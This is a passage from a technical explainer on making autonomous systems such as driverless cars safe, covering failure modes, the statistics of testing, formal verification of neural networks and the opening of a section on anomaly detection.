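# Combining verification, monitoring and redundancy to make autonomous systems safe

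## How safe an autonomous system must be, and what testing can show

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, drone or warehouse robot, senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person directing each step. Many of these systems contain a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Learned components can do things that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image. They also make mistakes that are hard to foresee, and in a car or an aircraft a mistake can kill people. Assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that such a system is safe enough to use. The level of safety required varies by industry. No practical amount of testing can show that a system meets the strictest requirements, which is the main reason engineers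 also need other methods.

A self-driving car in a city might use a neural network, the obstacle detector, to check each camera image for anything in the car's path. If the network detects an obstacle, the car brakes.

A fault is a defect in this system, such as a quirk of the network that makes it overlook people in dark coats under street lighting. A fault can be present for years without causing a failure. A failure is an event in which the car does not do what it should, such as not braking when someone in a dark coat steps out. The hazard is the dangerous situation that follows, in which the car is moving at speed towards a person and nothing is about to stop it. A demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to act, here any obstacle that requires braking. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the function fails on a randomly chosen demand. It depends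 on the conditions in which demands arise, because the same detector may do well at noon and badly at dusk. A pfd is therefore meaningful only for a stated operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather in which the car is meant to work.

### Seven ways for the car to fail

| Failure mode | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar input | An overturned lorry blocks the lane, and the training images contained nothing like it. |
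| Error on familiar input | The detector misses an ordinary pedestrian in daylight, after training on thousands of similar ones. |
| Wrong or missing requirement | The specification calls for braking only for objects taller than 30 cm, and a person is lying in the road. |
| Deliberate attack | Someone prints a pattern on a jacket that makes the detector ignore the wearer. |
| Hardware or timing fault | The camera loses power, or the computer delivers its answer half a second late. |
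| Faulty interaction between components or with a human | The detector finds the obstacle but the braking software misreads its message, or the car hands control to a person who is not watching. |
| Change after deployment | A software update alters the detector, or a new kind of scooter appears on the streets. |

A real accident can involve several of these at once. The table includes the handover to a human because designers often think of the human as a protection and may overlook the failures a handover can cause. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on three workshops of researchers and officials, lists coordination between a system and its operator as an additional source of failures.

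Engineers have five main methods for making autonomous systems safe. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets a specification (a precise statement of what it must or must not do) for every input in a stated set. Anomaly detection checks during operation whether an input differs from those the learned component was trained to handle. Redundancy gives the system more than one channel, such as two parts of a car that can each trigger the brakes. Runtime assurance uses a monitor that hands control from an unproven controller to a simpler, verified one. Testing runs the system on a sample of demands (situations that require it to act), in simulation or on the road, and counts the failures.

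Testing is the oldest of these methods, but it is much less effective for learned components. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, NASA researcher Goodloe describes how it works for conventional aircraft software. Engineers refine the requirements into a specification precise enough to determine the correct output for any input. For the most critical code, the guidelines then require tests in which every decision in the program, and every condition within it, takes each possible outcome. Goodloe points out that a bird classifier has no such specification, because there are gigabytes of pictures but no statement of what makes something a hummingbird. The same is true for pedestrians. Testers can check that their inputs activate every neuron in the network, but this is easy to achieve and tells them little. They are left with a statistical argument from the number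 of trials and the number of failures, and how much that can show depends on how low the permitted failure rate is.

### What the rules require

Aviation has the best-known target, at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. American regulations require such conditions to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines, without a number, as not expected to happen in the whole operating life of all airplanes of a given type. The number comes from guidance on how to comply. European guidance, as summarized by the training company Sassofia (2024), sets 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as the upper limit for each catastrophic failure condition and treats it as an approximate value for "extremely improbable". Another Sassofia summary (2024)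 describes the numerical ranges as "aids to engineering judgment".

The target of 10⁻⁹ per hour is based on accident rates from the 1970s. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, there were then roughly four accidents per million flying hours worldwide. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of those, their share was four per 10 million hours, and the objective became fewer than one per 10 million, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A large aircraft was assumed, without measurement, to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each was allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The European regulator nonetheless plans to apply the target to electric vertical take-off aircraft carrying passengers over congested areas, the International Federation of Airworthiness reports.

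The aviation requirement has a second part, which applies however improbable a failure is. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an older guidance document, tells designers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight and to make sure the aircraft can still fly and land safely.

The nuclear industry states some of its targets as a probability of failure on demand (pfd), because a reactor's protection system rarely has to act. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British reactor, needed a pfd of 10⁻⁷, and that of its proposed successor, the UK EPR, needed 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note the stricter target with some dismay, since the ability to check such claims had not improved to match.

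The usual benchmark for cars is the human driver. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the 2013 American rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. At 25 miles per hour, that death rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly three times the allowance for all of an aircraft's systems together.

These rates also limit how often the obstacle detector can fail. Even a pfd of 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 demands, may be too high. Suppose, for illustration, that the car meets an obstacle requiring braking once every 1,000 miles. With that pfd, it would fail to brake once every 10 million miles, or ten times per 100 million. Most of these failures might end in a dent or a near miss, but if more than about one in nine killed somebody, this fault alone would make the car deadlier than the average human driver.

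### How many failure-free trials a claim needs

Suppose the detector's true pfd is p. The chance that it handles one demand correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it handles n independent demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the pfd is below p needs a run long enough that a detector with a pfd of p would get through it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

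The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. For a pfd of 10⁻⁴, the exact formula gives 29,956 demands and this approximation gives 30,000.

| Claim | Failure-free evidence for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| Detector pfd below 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 demands |
| Sizewell B target, pfd below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million demands |
| UK EPR target, pfd below 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion demands |
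| Road deaths below 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| One catastrophic aircraft failure condition, below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours |

The arithmetic holds only under conditions that are easy to break. The test demands must come from the same mix that the car will meet in service. They must also be independent, so 30,000 consecutive video frames of one pedestrian count as roughly one demand. Testers must notice every failure, and the detector must not change during the trials.

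A good detector can also fail the test. One with a pfd of 10⁻⁵, ten times better than the claim requires, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 demands. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 demands to support the same claim.

Kalra and Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, applied the formula to road deaths and got the 275 million miles in the table. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and it would have to do so without a single death. Any death would make the required distance longer. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, enough to see 96 deaths, which would take about 400 years. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance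 of detecting the difference. They concluded that test driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe before they go on sale. Injuries are common enough that a few million miles can support a claim about them.

### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did the corresponding calculation for flight software at NASA. Their example is a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and fault-tolerant flight computers are so expensive that a tester could rarely afford more than ten.

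Engineers fix the bugs they find in testing, so perhaps one can plot the software's improvement and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as the experimenters removed six bugs, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the data fairly well. Extending the line, they found that reaching the required failure rate would mean removing 23 bugs. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs per second. Speeding up the tests helps only in unusual cases. For a slow system that takes one input a minute, with tests running a thousand times faster than real time, finding the last bug in the same program would still take 42 years.

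Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the returns from testing diminish. Faults that cause frequent failures are found and fixed early, so the ones that remain are, almost by definition, those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

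They also explain this in terms of betting odds. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To reach even odds on a billion hours, this person would have to watch it run for a billion hours. Anyone who wants the same confidence from less testing must have another reason for it. In their example, an observer who wants even odds on a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must more or less believe from the start that the program will run that long. A developer's good record justifies less of this belief than one might hope. If a method of building software has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no prior view should put the chance of success next time at 11/12, which is far too low.

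Some experienced practitioners object that it makes no sense to attach probabilities to design faults, and that demanding them invites self-delusion. Others accept the calculations but conclude that, since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators are right to certify software by the quality of its development process. Littlewood and Strigini answered both groups in their 2011 retrospective. They argued that deciding whether one development process gives better assurance than another already requires a judgement about how often its products will fail, which is a probability even if nobody writes it down. Their answer seems right, but it leaves regulators in a difficult position. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, remarks that expensive analyses claiming very rare accidents are "so often wrong".

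The limit on what testing can show depends on how many trials someone can run, and neither paper sets a fixed one. Readers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with a floor of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, but the two deny having proposed one. Road mileage has moved the limit, and so has cheap computing, which lets simulators run enormous numbers of tests. Simulation results can be trusted only if the simulator is faithful and the program that marks the answers is correct, and both are open to doubt.

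### What driverless mileage can show in 2026

Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The total through September 2025 was 127 million (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025), so more than half of the 271.3 million miles were driven in the following nine months.

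Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. It counts 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21, a reduction of 95%. The reduction is 96% for injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for front-to-rear injury crashes.

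The published percentages imply that the fleet had about three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The usual 95% interval around three ends just below nine, so chance is not a plausible explanation of the gap. Bias might explain a little of it. The analysis is the company's own, although it draws on crash reports that the government requires and publishes, and its methods have passed peer review. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance. Within that operational design domain, there is strong evidence that the fleet has injured fewer people per mile than human drivers.

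It is harder to show that an autonomous system reduces deaths. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies to a record without a death, and Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes. The company says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and the arithmetic supports this. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so even a record without a death would fall just short of 95% confidence. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor match for city streets.

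The miles driven also don't give a probability of failure on demand (pfd) for the obstacle detector, because they reflect the performance of the whole car, including its other sensors, its planning software and the staff who advise it remotely. To estimate the detector's pfd, an engineer would need a log of each demand on the detector and how it responded.

Waymo's totals pool every software release since the service began, so they are a fair measure of the fleet's effect on road safety so far. But the next release is a different program, and the 3/p rule strictly counts only trials of the program under test. Most updates presumably change little and improve the car, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, that there is no upper bound on the harm a bad fix can do, and that long running without failure seems the only way to rule this out. Bayesian methods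 can give some weight to evidence from earlier releases if there is reason to think the new one is similar. Waymo evaluates each candidate release against separate criteria before it goes on the road, rather than relying on past mileage to approve it.

Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles in total through March, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million in the three months to March. At that pace, if every car ran a new release, the release could show from its own miles in less than a month that its rate of serious-injury crashes was below the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. By the 3/p rule, this would take about 14 million miles without such a crash. Showing the same for deaths would take well over a year of driving without a death or another update.

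## Formal verification: what a proof about a neural network covers

Formal verification has two advantages over testing. A proof covers every input in the stated set rather than a sample, and engineers can rerun it after a software update, sometimes within seconds. Such proofs are now routine for small networks with a handful of input variables. They also exist for networks that process camera images, but each covers far fewer situations than readers might expect from a proof.

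### The problem, stated exactly

A neural network is a function f. It takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes another list f(x), such as a score for each kind of object. To verify the network, an engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and then tries to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample, and a single one refutes the claim. A verifier is a program that looks for a proof or a counterexample.

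For the car's obstacle detector, the engineer might start from one photograph of a pedestrian. X could be every image whose pixel values are all within one step of the photograph's on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and Y every output that would make the car brake. Researchers call this property local robustness. A colour image of 52 by 52 pixels contains 8,112 numbers, so X holds roughly 3⁸¹¹² images, a count with 3,871 digits. A proof covers all of these images, which are far too many to test, though they would look identical to a person. A developer with proofs around 30,000 independent photographs has better evidence than one who only tested those photographs, but under the 3/p rule both have seen 30,000 demands.

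A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", which wastes the engineer's time but is not dangerous. An unsound verifier can certify an unsafe network, which could then cause a fatal accident.

A proof about f also does not prove that the car is safe. The car is safe if it stops before it reaches the person, which depends on the camera, the brakes, the road surface and what the person does next, all of which are outside f.

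### How a verifier finds a proof

Most of the networks that researchers verify are built from ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so a negative sum becomes zero. Here is a network with two of them, for inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

The claim to prove is that y ≤ 1.5. It is true because y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, which cannot exceed 1. A verifier has to prove the claim mechanically, using a method that also works on networks nobody can understand by inspection.

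**Constraint solving** searches for a counterexample to the claim. The verifier takes the network's equations, adds the condition y > 1.5, and looks for values that satisfy everything at once. If there are none, the claim holds. The search is difficult because the max function in each of the two neurons can output either zero or the neuron's sum unchanged. Once the verifier has picked one of these cases for each neuron, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and a standard algorithm can solve those quickly. The example has four combinations of cases. If both neurons output zero, y is 0. If only h₁ is active, y is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. By symmetry, y is also at most 1 if only h₂ is active. If both are active, x₁ must equal x₂, so y is again 0. No combination reaches 1.5, so the claim is proved.

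With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Reluplex, a verifier that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids most of them. It first solves the linear part while ignoring the max functions, then repairs the neurons whose values are wrong, and splits into cases only for neurons that it has to repair repeatedly. Later constraint solvers also record which choices caused a contradiction and skip every other combination that contains them.

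**Interval bounds** take much less computation. The verifier passes ranges of values through the network one layer at a time. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, which gives y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove y ≤ 1.5, because it allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1 at once, although one of them is always zero.

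**Linear relaxation** keeps track of the connection. For z between −1 and 1, the straight line (z + 1)/2 never drops below max(0, z), so the verifier can use the line as an upper bound. This gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2
h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2

When the verifier adds the two lines, the inputs cancel and y ≤ 1, which proves the claim. For a general range from l to u with zero in between, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The resulting bound can be loose. When x₁ equals x₂, for example, y is 0, but the lines only guarantee that it is at most 1. In a deep network, this looseness can grow from layer to layer until the final bound is useless.

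**Branch and bound** removes slack by splitting the problem. Suppose a verifier using only intervals can prove only that y ≤ 2. It can split X by the sign of x₁ − x₂. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ − x₁ is never positive, so h₂ = 0 and y ≤ 1. By symmetry, y ≤ 1 in the other half too, so the claim holds on all of X. On a larger network, the verifier computes bounds, picks a neuron whose sign is still uncertain, splits on it, and repeats until it proves the claim on every piece or finds a counterexample. Many neurons have the same sign throughout X and never need a split. But each split can double the work, and the verifier runs out of time on hard problems.

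The strongest current tools combine the last two methods and run them on graphics processors, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Verifiers also differ in which problems they can solve. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden thesis, compared two that scored similarly in part of the 2022 competition and found that each had solved many problems the other could not. An engineer who runs several verifiers can therefore expect to solve more problems than with the best one alone.

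### ACAS Xu

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers work with 45 neural networks that choose its turn advisories. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers set during training. The network takes five inputs describing the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

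Because each input has a physical meaning, engineers can write requirements for these networks in ordinary terms. For example, one property is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Of the ten properties, four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 verification problems.

When Katz and colleagues first attempted such problems, each one could take from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues gave each tool 116 seconds per problem, and three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. One of the three, α,β-CROWN from the University of Illinois and its partners, needed less than three seconds for most of the problems.

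The 47 refutations are as useful as the proofs, since each gives developers an exact situation in which the network breaks its requirement. Each property concerns a single piece of advice at a single moment, so even 186 proofs would not have shown that two aircraft never collide. That also depends on how the aircraft respond and on the advice that follows.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The results below are all for this tool.

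| Network | Claim | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | The advisory meets a stated property | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image-based controller for a taxiing aircraft, 203,000 parameters | The output stays close to a simple formula | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
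| Cut-down YOLO object detector, 52 × 52 pixel images | It still finds the object after small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers trained to make proofs easier | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The result for VGGNet-16 shows that a network's size alone no longer prevents verification. The size of the set X that the engineer chooses and the way the developers trained the network matter more. The results for the traffic sign networks are a reason for caution about cars. One of these networks recognises 96% of German road signs correctly, but no tool in the competition proved any of the 45 claims, in tests that allowed changes of between 1 and 15 steps per pixel.

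Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. The competition's organisers give figures for classifiers of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. One network labels 83.5% of the test images correctly, and a verifier can prove that its answer stays the same for 66.0% when each pixel changes by up to 2 steps. For a network of the same design and changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Such methods are far from showing that an obstacle detector fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, at least if every demand needs its own proof.

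The 94% does not measure the share of real safety requirements that a verifier can settle, because the participants vote on which problems count in the main track. Some of the people who propose problems remove the easy ones, and others choose networks that suit verification. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 46% of the main track using linear bounds and a quick search for counterexamples.

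Outside the competition, the research is broad but still mostly small in scale. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, searched four digital libraries for work from 2020 to mid-2025 and selected 46 studies. They sort these as follows:

| Approach | Studies |
| --- | --- |
| Computing the range of possible outputs (reachability) | 12 |
| Constraint solving | 11 |
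| Model checking, which explores every state of a simplified model | 9 |
| Monitoring a formal property while the system runs | 7 |
| Integer programming, with a yes-or-no variable for each neuron's case | 4 |
| Shields, barrier functions and risk estimates | 1 each |

Neural network controllers are the most common application, with 11 studies, while five study perception in general and two more study networks that label every pixel in an image. That balance makes sense because a controller often has only a few meaningful inputs, while a camera has thousands that mean little individually. Newcomb and Ochoa add that the networks are small or medium-sized, that few authors tried their method in realistic conditions, and that nearly all of them verify a network only after training. Only seven of the 46 studies explicitly discuss their own limitations.

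### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

The obstacle detector should report a pedestrian whenever there is one. To prove that it does, an engineer would have to define X as the set of all images that show a pedestrian, and nobody can write that set down. Goodloe described the same gap for hummingbirds. If someone could write an exact rule for which pixel values show a person, the car could use that rule instead of the network.

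Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from a photograph that a person has already labelled and assuming that the label still holds after a small change. Changing each pixel by one brightness step surely does not turn a person into a lamp post. This assumption works only for tiny changes, not for those that occur when a real pedestrian turns round, opens an umbrella or walks behind a van. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, which covers indoor images taken by a moving camera, the camera moves about a hundredth of a millimetre.

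The best reply so far is to let a second network define the images. Researchers train a generator, which produces an image from a few numbers, and attach it to the network they want to check. The combined network has only a few inputs, all of which an engineer can bound. In one example from the competition, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead, plus four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces the image the car's camera would capture. The network being checked then estimates the distance from that image. The claim to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the true distance for every combination of inputs in a small range. Of 21 such claims, α,β-CROWN proved eight and refuted 12.

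This is much closer to what a car needs than a claim about brightness steps, and the taxiing aircraft example in the table uses the same idea. But the proof covers only the pictures that the generator can draw. If the generator never learned to draw an overturned lorry, the proof doesn't cover scenes that contain one. The distance example has a further weakness, because the researchers trained the generator and the distance estimator together. A proof shows that the two networks agree, but both could be wrong in the same way.

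Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, suggest taking requirements from the driving task instead of defining objects. For example, an obstacle should not vanish between one frame and the next, and nothing should move in a physically impossible way. An engineer can state such rules without defining what a pedestrian looks like. The rules are necessary but not sufficient, because a detector that never sees the pedestrian satisfies both. Fulton and colleagues also point out that the tools for reasoning about change over time handle perhaps 10 to 15 equations well, while the tools that can handle large image networks do not model time.

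### A proof about the car assumes a model of the world

Engineers can prove things about a whole vehicle if they describe it with equations. Fulton and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a stop sign. The car is at position x, the sign is at m, and the car's speed is v. It can accelerate at up to A and brake at b, and its controller makes a new choice at least every ε seconds. Braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the car can always stop in time if it starts with

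v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

Before it accelerates, the controller must check that it could still stop if it sped up for the full ε seconds and only then braked. In that time the car covers vε + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε. Adding the braking distance from the new speed and rearranging gives the condition

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

A car that accelerates only when this condition holds, and otherwise brakes, never passes the sign, however long it drives and whatever choices it makes. A computer can check the proof of this. At 10 metres per second, with b = 5, A = 2 and ε = 0.1, the car may accelerate only if the sign is at least 11.4 metres away.

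Suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 metres per second squared. A car that accelerates at the permitted limit then stops about 7 metres beyond the sign. The proof contains no error, but its value of b was wrong. The value of m can be wrong too, because the proof takes it as given, but a real car has to estimate it from its cameras. If the detector places the sign three metres too far away, the car may stop three metres past it. If the detector misses the sign, the controller has no m to check.

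Fulton and colleagues trace these problems to three assumptions behind most proofs about vehicles: that the system already knows where the relevant objects are, that the designer knows what every agent might do, and that the equations of motion are accurate enough. All three are doubtful for a driverless car in a city. A proof about a network also holds only for one exact set of parameters, which a memory fault can change. One group covered in Newcomb and Ochoa's review flipped individual bits in a network's stored parameters and used a verifier to find which safety properties no longer held.

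The car can check the proof's assumptions while it is driving. If the proof assumes that the brakes can slow the car at 5 metres per second squared, the car can measure its deceleration every time it brakes and raise an alarm when the figure falls short. This is an improvement, but it leaves open what the car should do after the alarm. Fulton and colleagues would like the car to work out a corrected model and immediately derive a new, provably safe controller. They had early success with a program that learned the effects of its own actions, but they call the experiments exploratory.

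Researchers can also divide the proof into parts. Zhou and Tripakis, in a 2024 study that Newcomb and Ochoa include, look for a set of safe states that the system can never leave once it is inside. They use one tool to prove the part about the network and another to prove the part about its surroundings. Genin and colleagues did something similar in 2021 for a learned controller that avoids mid-air collisions by climbing or descending. They calculated which commands are safe in each situation, divided the dangerous situations into small blocks, and used a solver to check the network's command throughout each block. The resulting map shows where the controller is provably safe and where it may not be. Such maps cover much more than the original ACAS Xu properties, but they still depend on the equations for how the aircraft move.

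Researchers disagree about how far to take formal verification. Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, thought it unrealistic to expect to verify every part of an autonomous system. They considered this far harder than proving every desirable property of a microprocessor with billions of transistors, so they preferred runtime monitoring and runtime assurance. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope instead for a model of the world good enough to support a proof about the whole system. For today's cars, Xiang and colleagues' position seems stronger. A small fallback controller with a clear specification can realistically be verified, and the proof can then support a low probability of imperfection, the chance that the controller has any fault that could ever make it fail dangerously.

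### A verifier can be wrong

Verifiers are large programs, and they have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong. These wrong answers include both false proofs, which are dangerous, and missing or invalid counterexamples, which are mostly a nuisance. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 wrong answers, which its author blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one.

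One wrong answer in more than 3,000 is an excellent record, especially since the error came from a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. But that is still about three in 10,000, so an engineer who needs a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ cannot treat a verifier's output as certain. The true rate could be higher, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and can catch a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. On 200 problems about small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs, and the next best tool reported 123. ACT may have a better method or a bug. The results could not show which, because the people who compiled the set had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples.

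Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs. Single precision, a common floating-point format, keeps only about seven significant digits. For example, a network could add 16,777,216 to its input x in one layer and subtract it again in the next. In exact arithmetic the output is x. In single precision, for any x between 0 and 1, the sum rounds to 16,777,216 and the output is 0. If x were the detector's score for a pedestrian, a verifier could prove that a high score gets through, yet the car would receive zero. Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker could use such rounding errors to build networks that a supposedly exact verifier wrongly certified.

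Rounding also affects ordinary networks when an output lies very close to the limit. On a 2026 set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, but two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. So on at least one problem, a proof and a counterexample both earned full marks. This is probably because the organisers accept a counterexample that misses the required output by no more than 0.0001, but do not count it against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that the result in such cases can depend on the software that runs the network.

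Most of these problems have good remedies. A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding never makes a range too narrow. The French tool PyRAT does this on ordinary processors, and it had no known wrong answers in 2026. Researchers also build problems with known solutions to expose bugs. The most promising remedy is a verifier that writes out its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. For the two-neuron network, the proof would consist of the split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ and a line of arithmetic for each half. The competition's organisers want to require such proofs eventually. The need for them is growing, because few people will have read every line of a modern verifier. For example, two researchers had Anthropic's coding agent write Vibecheck over two months, and the tool came second in 2026 with no known wrong answers.

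A checked proof about exact numbers would still miss the rounding trick, because the car's computer does not use exact numbers. To catch it, the verifier has to model the car's actual arithmetic. This is easiest for networks that developers have compressed to run on small chips with fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits. Newcomb and Ochoa describe two groups that turned the operations of these networks into constraints for an integer-programming solver. A third group verified the largest possible difference between a compressed network and the original, so that a proof about the original can also apply to the version in the car if the proof leaves enough margin.

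## Anomaly detection: recognising inputs the system was not trained for

A proof about the obstacle detector covers only a stated set of inputs, and a car will meet many others. Anomaly detection is meant to catch these as they arrive. A second program, a kind of runtime monitor, scores how unusual each camera image is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Below, "monitor" refers only to this kind of program. The best monitors now detect most of the strange objects in standard test images, but they still raise far too many false alarms to control the brakes on their own, and they miss many of the errors that a network makes on ordinary images.

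### Strange, wrong and dangerous

Most monitors estimate how much an image differs from the training data. Engineers would rather know whether the network's output is wrong, and passengers care only whether the car is in danger. These often differ, because the network can process an unfamiliar image correctly and can make errors that don't endanger the car.

| Situation | Unlike the training data? | Output wrong? | Car in danger? |
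| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A billboard beside the road shows a giant upside-down face, and the obstacle detector correctly reports a clear lane. | Yes | No | No |
| An ordinary pedestrian crosses at noon, and the obstacle detector misses her. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The obstacle detector takes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck, and the car keeps a safe distance from it. | Probably | Yes | No |
| The obstacle detector finds a pedestrian, but the car is going too fast for an icy road. | No | No | Yes |

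Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) argue in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* that a monitor needs information about the car's situation to tell a harmless mistake from a hazard.

Researchers call the first of these tasks out-of-distribution detection. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the second out-of-model-scope detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it handles correctly. There is no equally clear definition of "unlike the training data". One of their networks classifies 93.7% of a set of small photographs correctly. When they brighten the photographs by factors of two, three and four, its accuracy falls to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. There is no obvious point in this decline at which the photographs become unlike the training data.

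### How a monitor scores an image

**Output confidence** is the simplest score. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts these scores into proportions that add up to one, dividing the exponential of each by the sum of all the exponentials. If the raw scores for pedestrian, vehicle and empty road are 6, 1 and 0, the proportion for pedestrian is 0.99. If they are 2, 1.5 and 1, it is only 0.51, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would raise an alarm.

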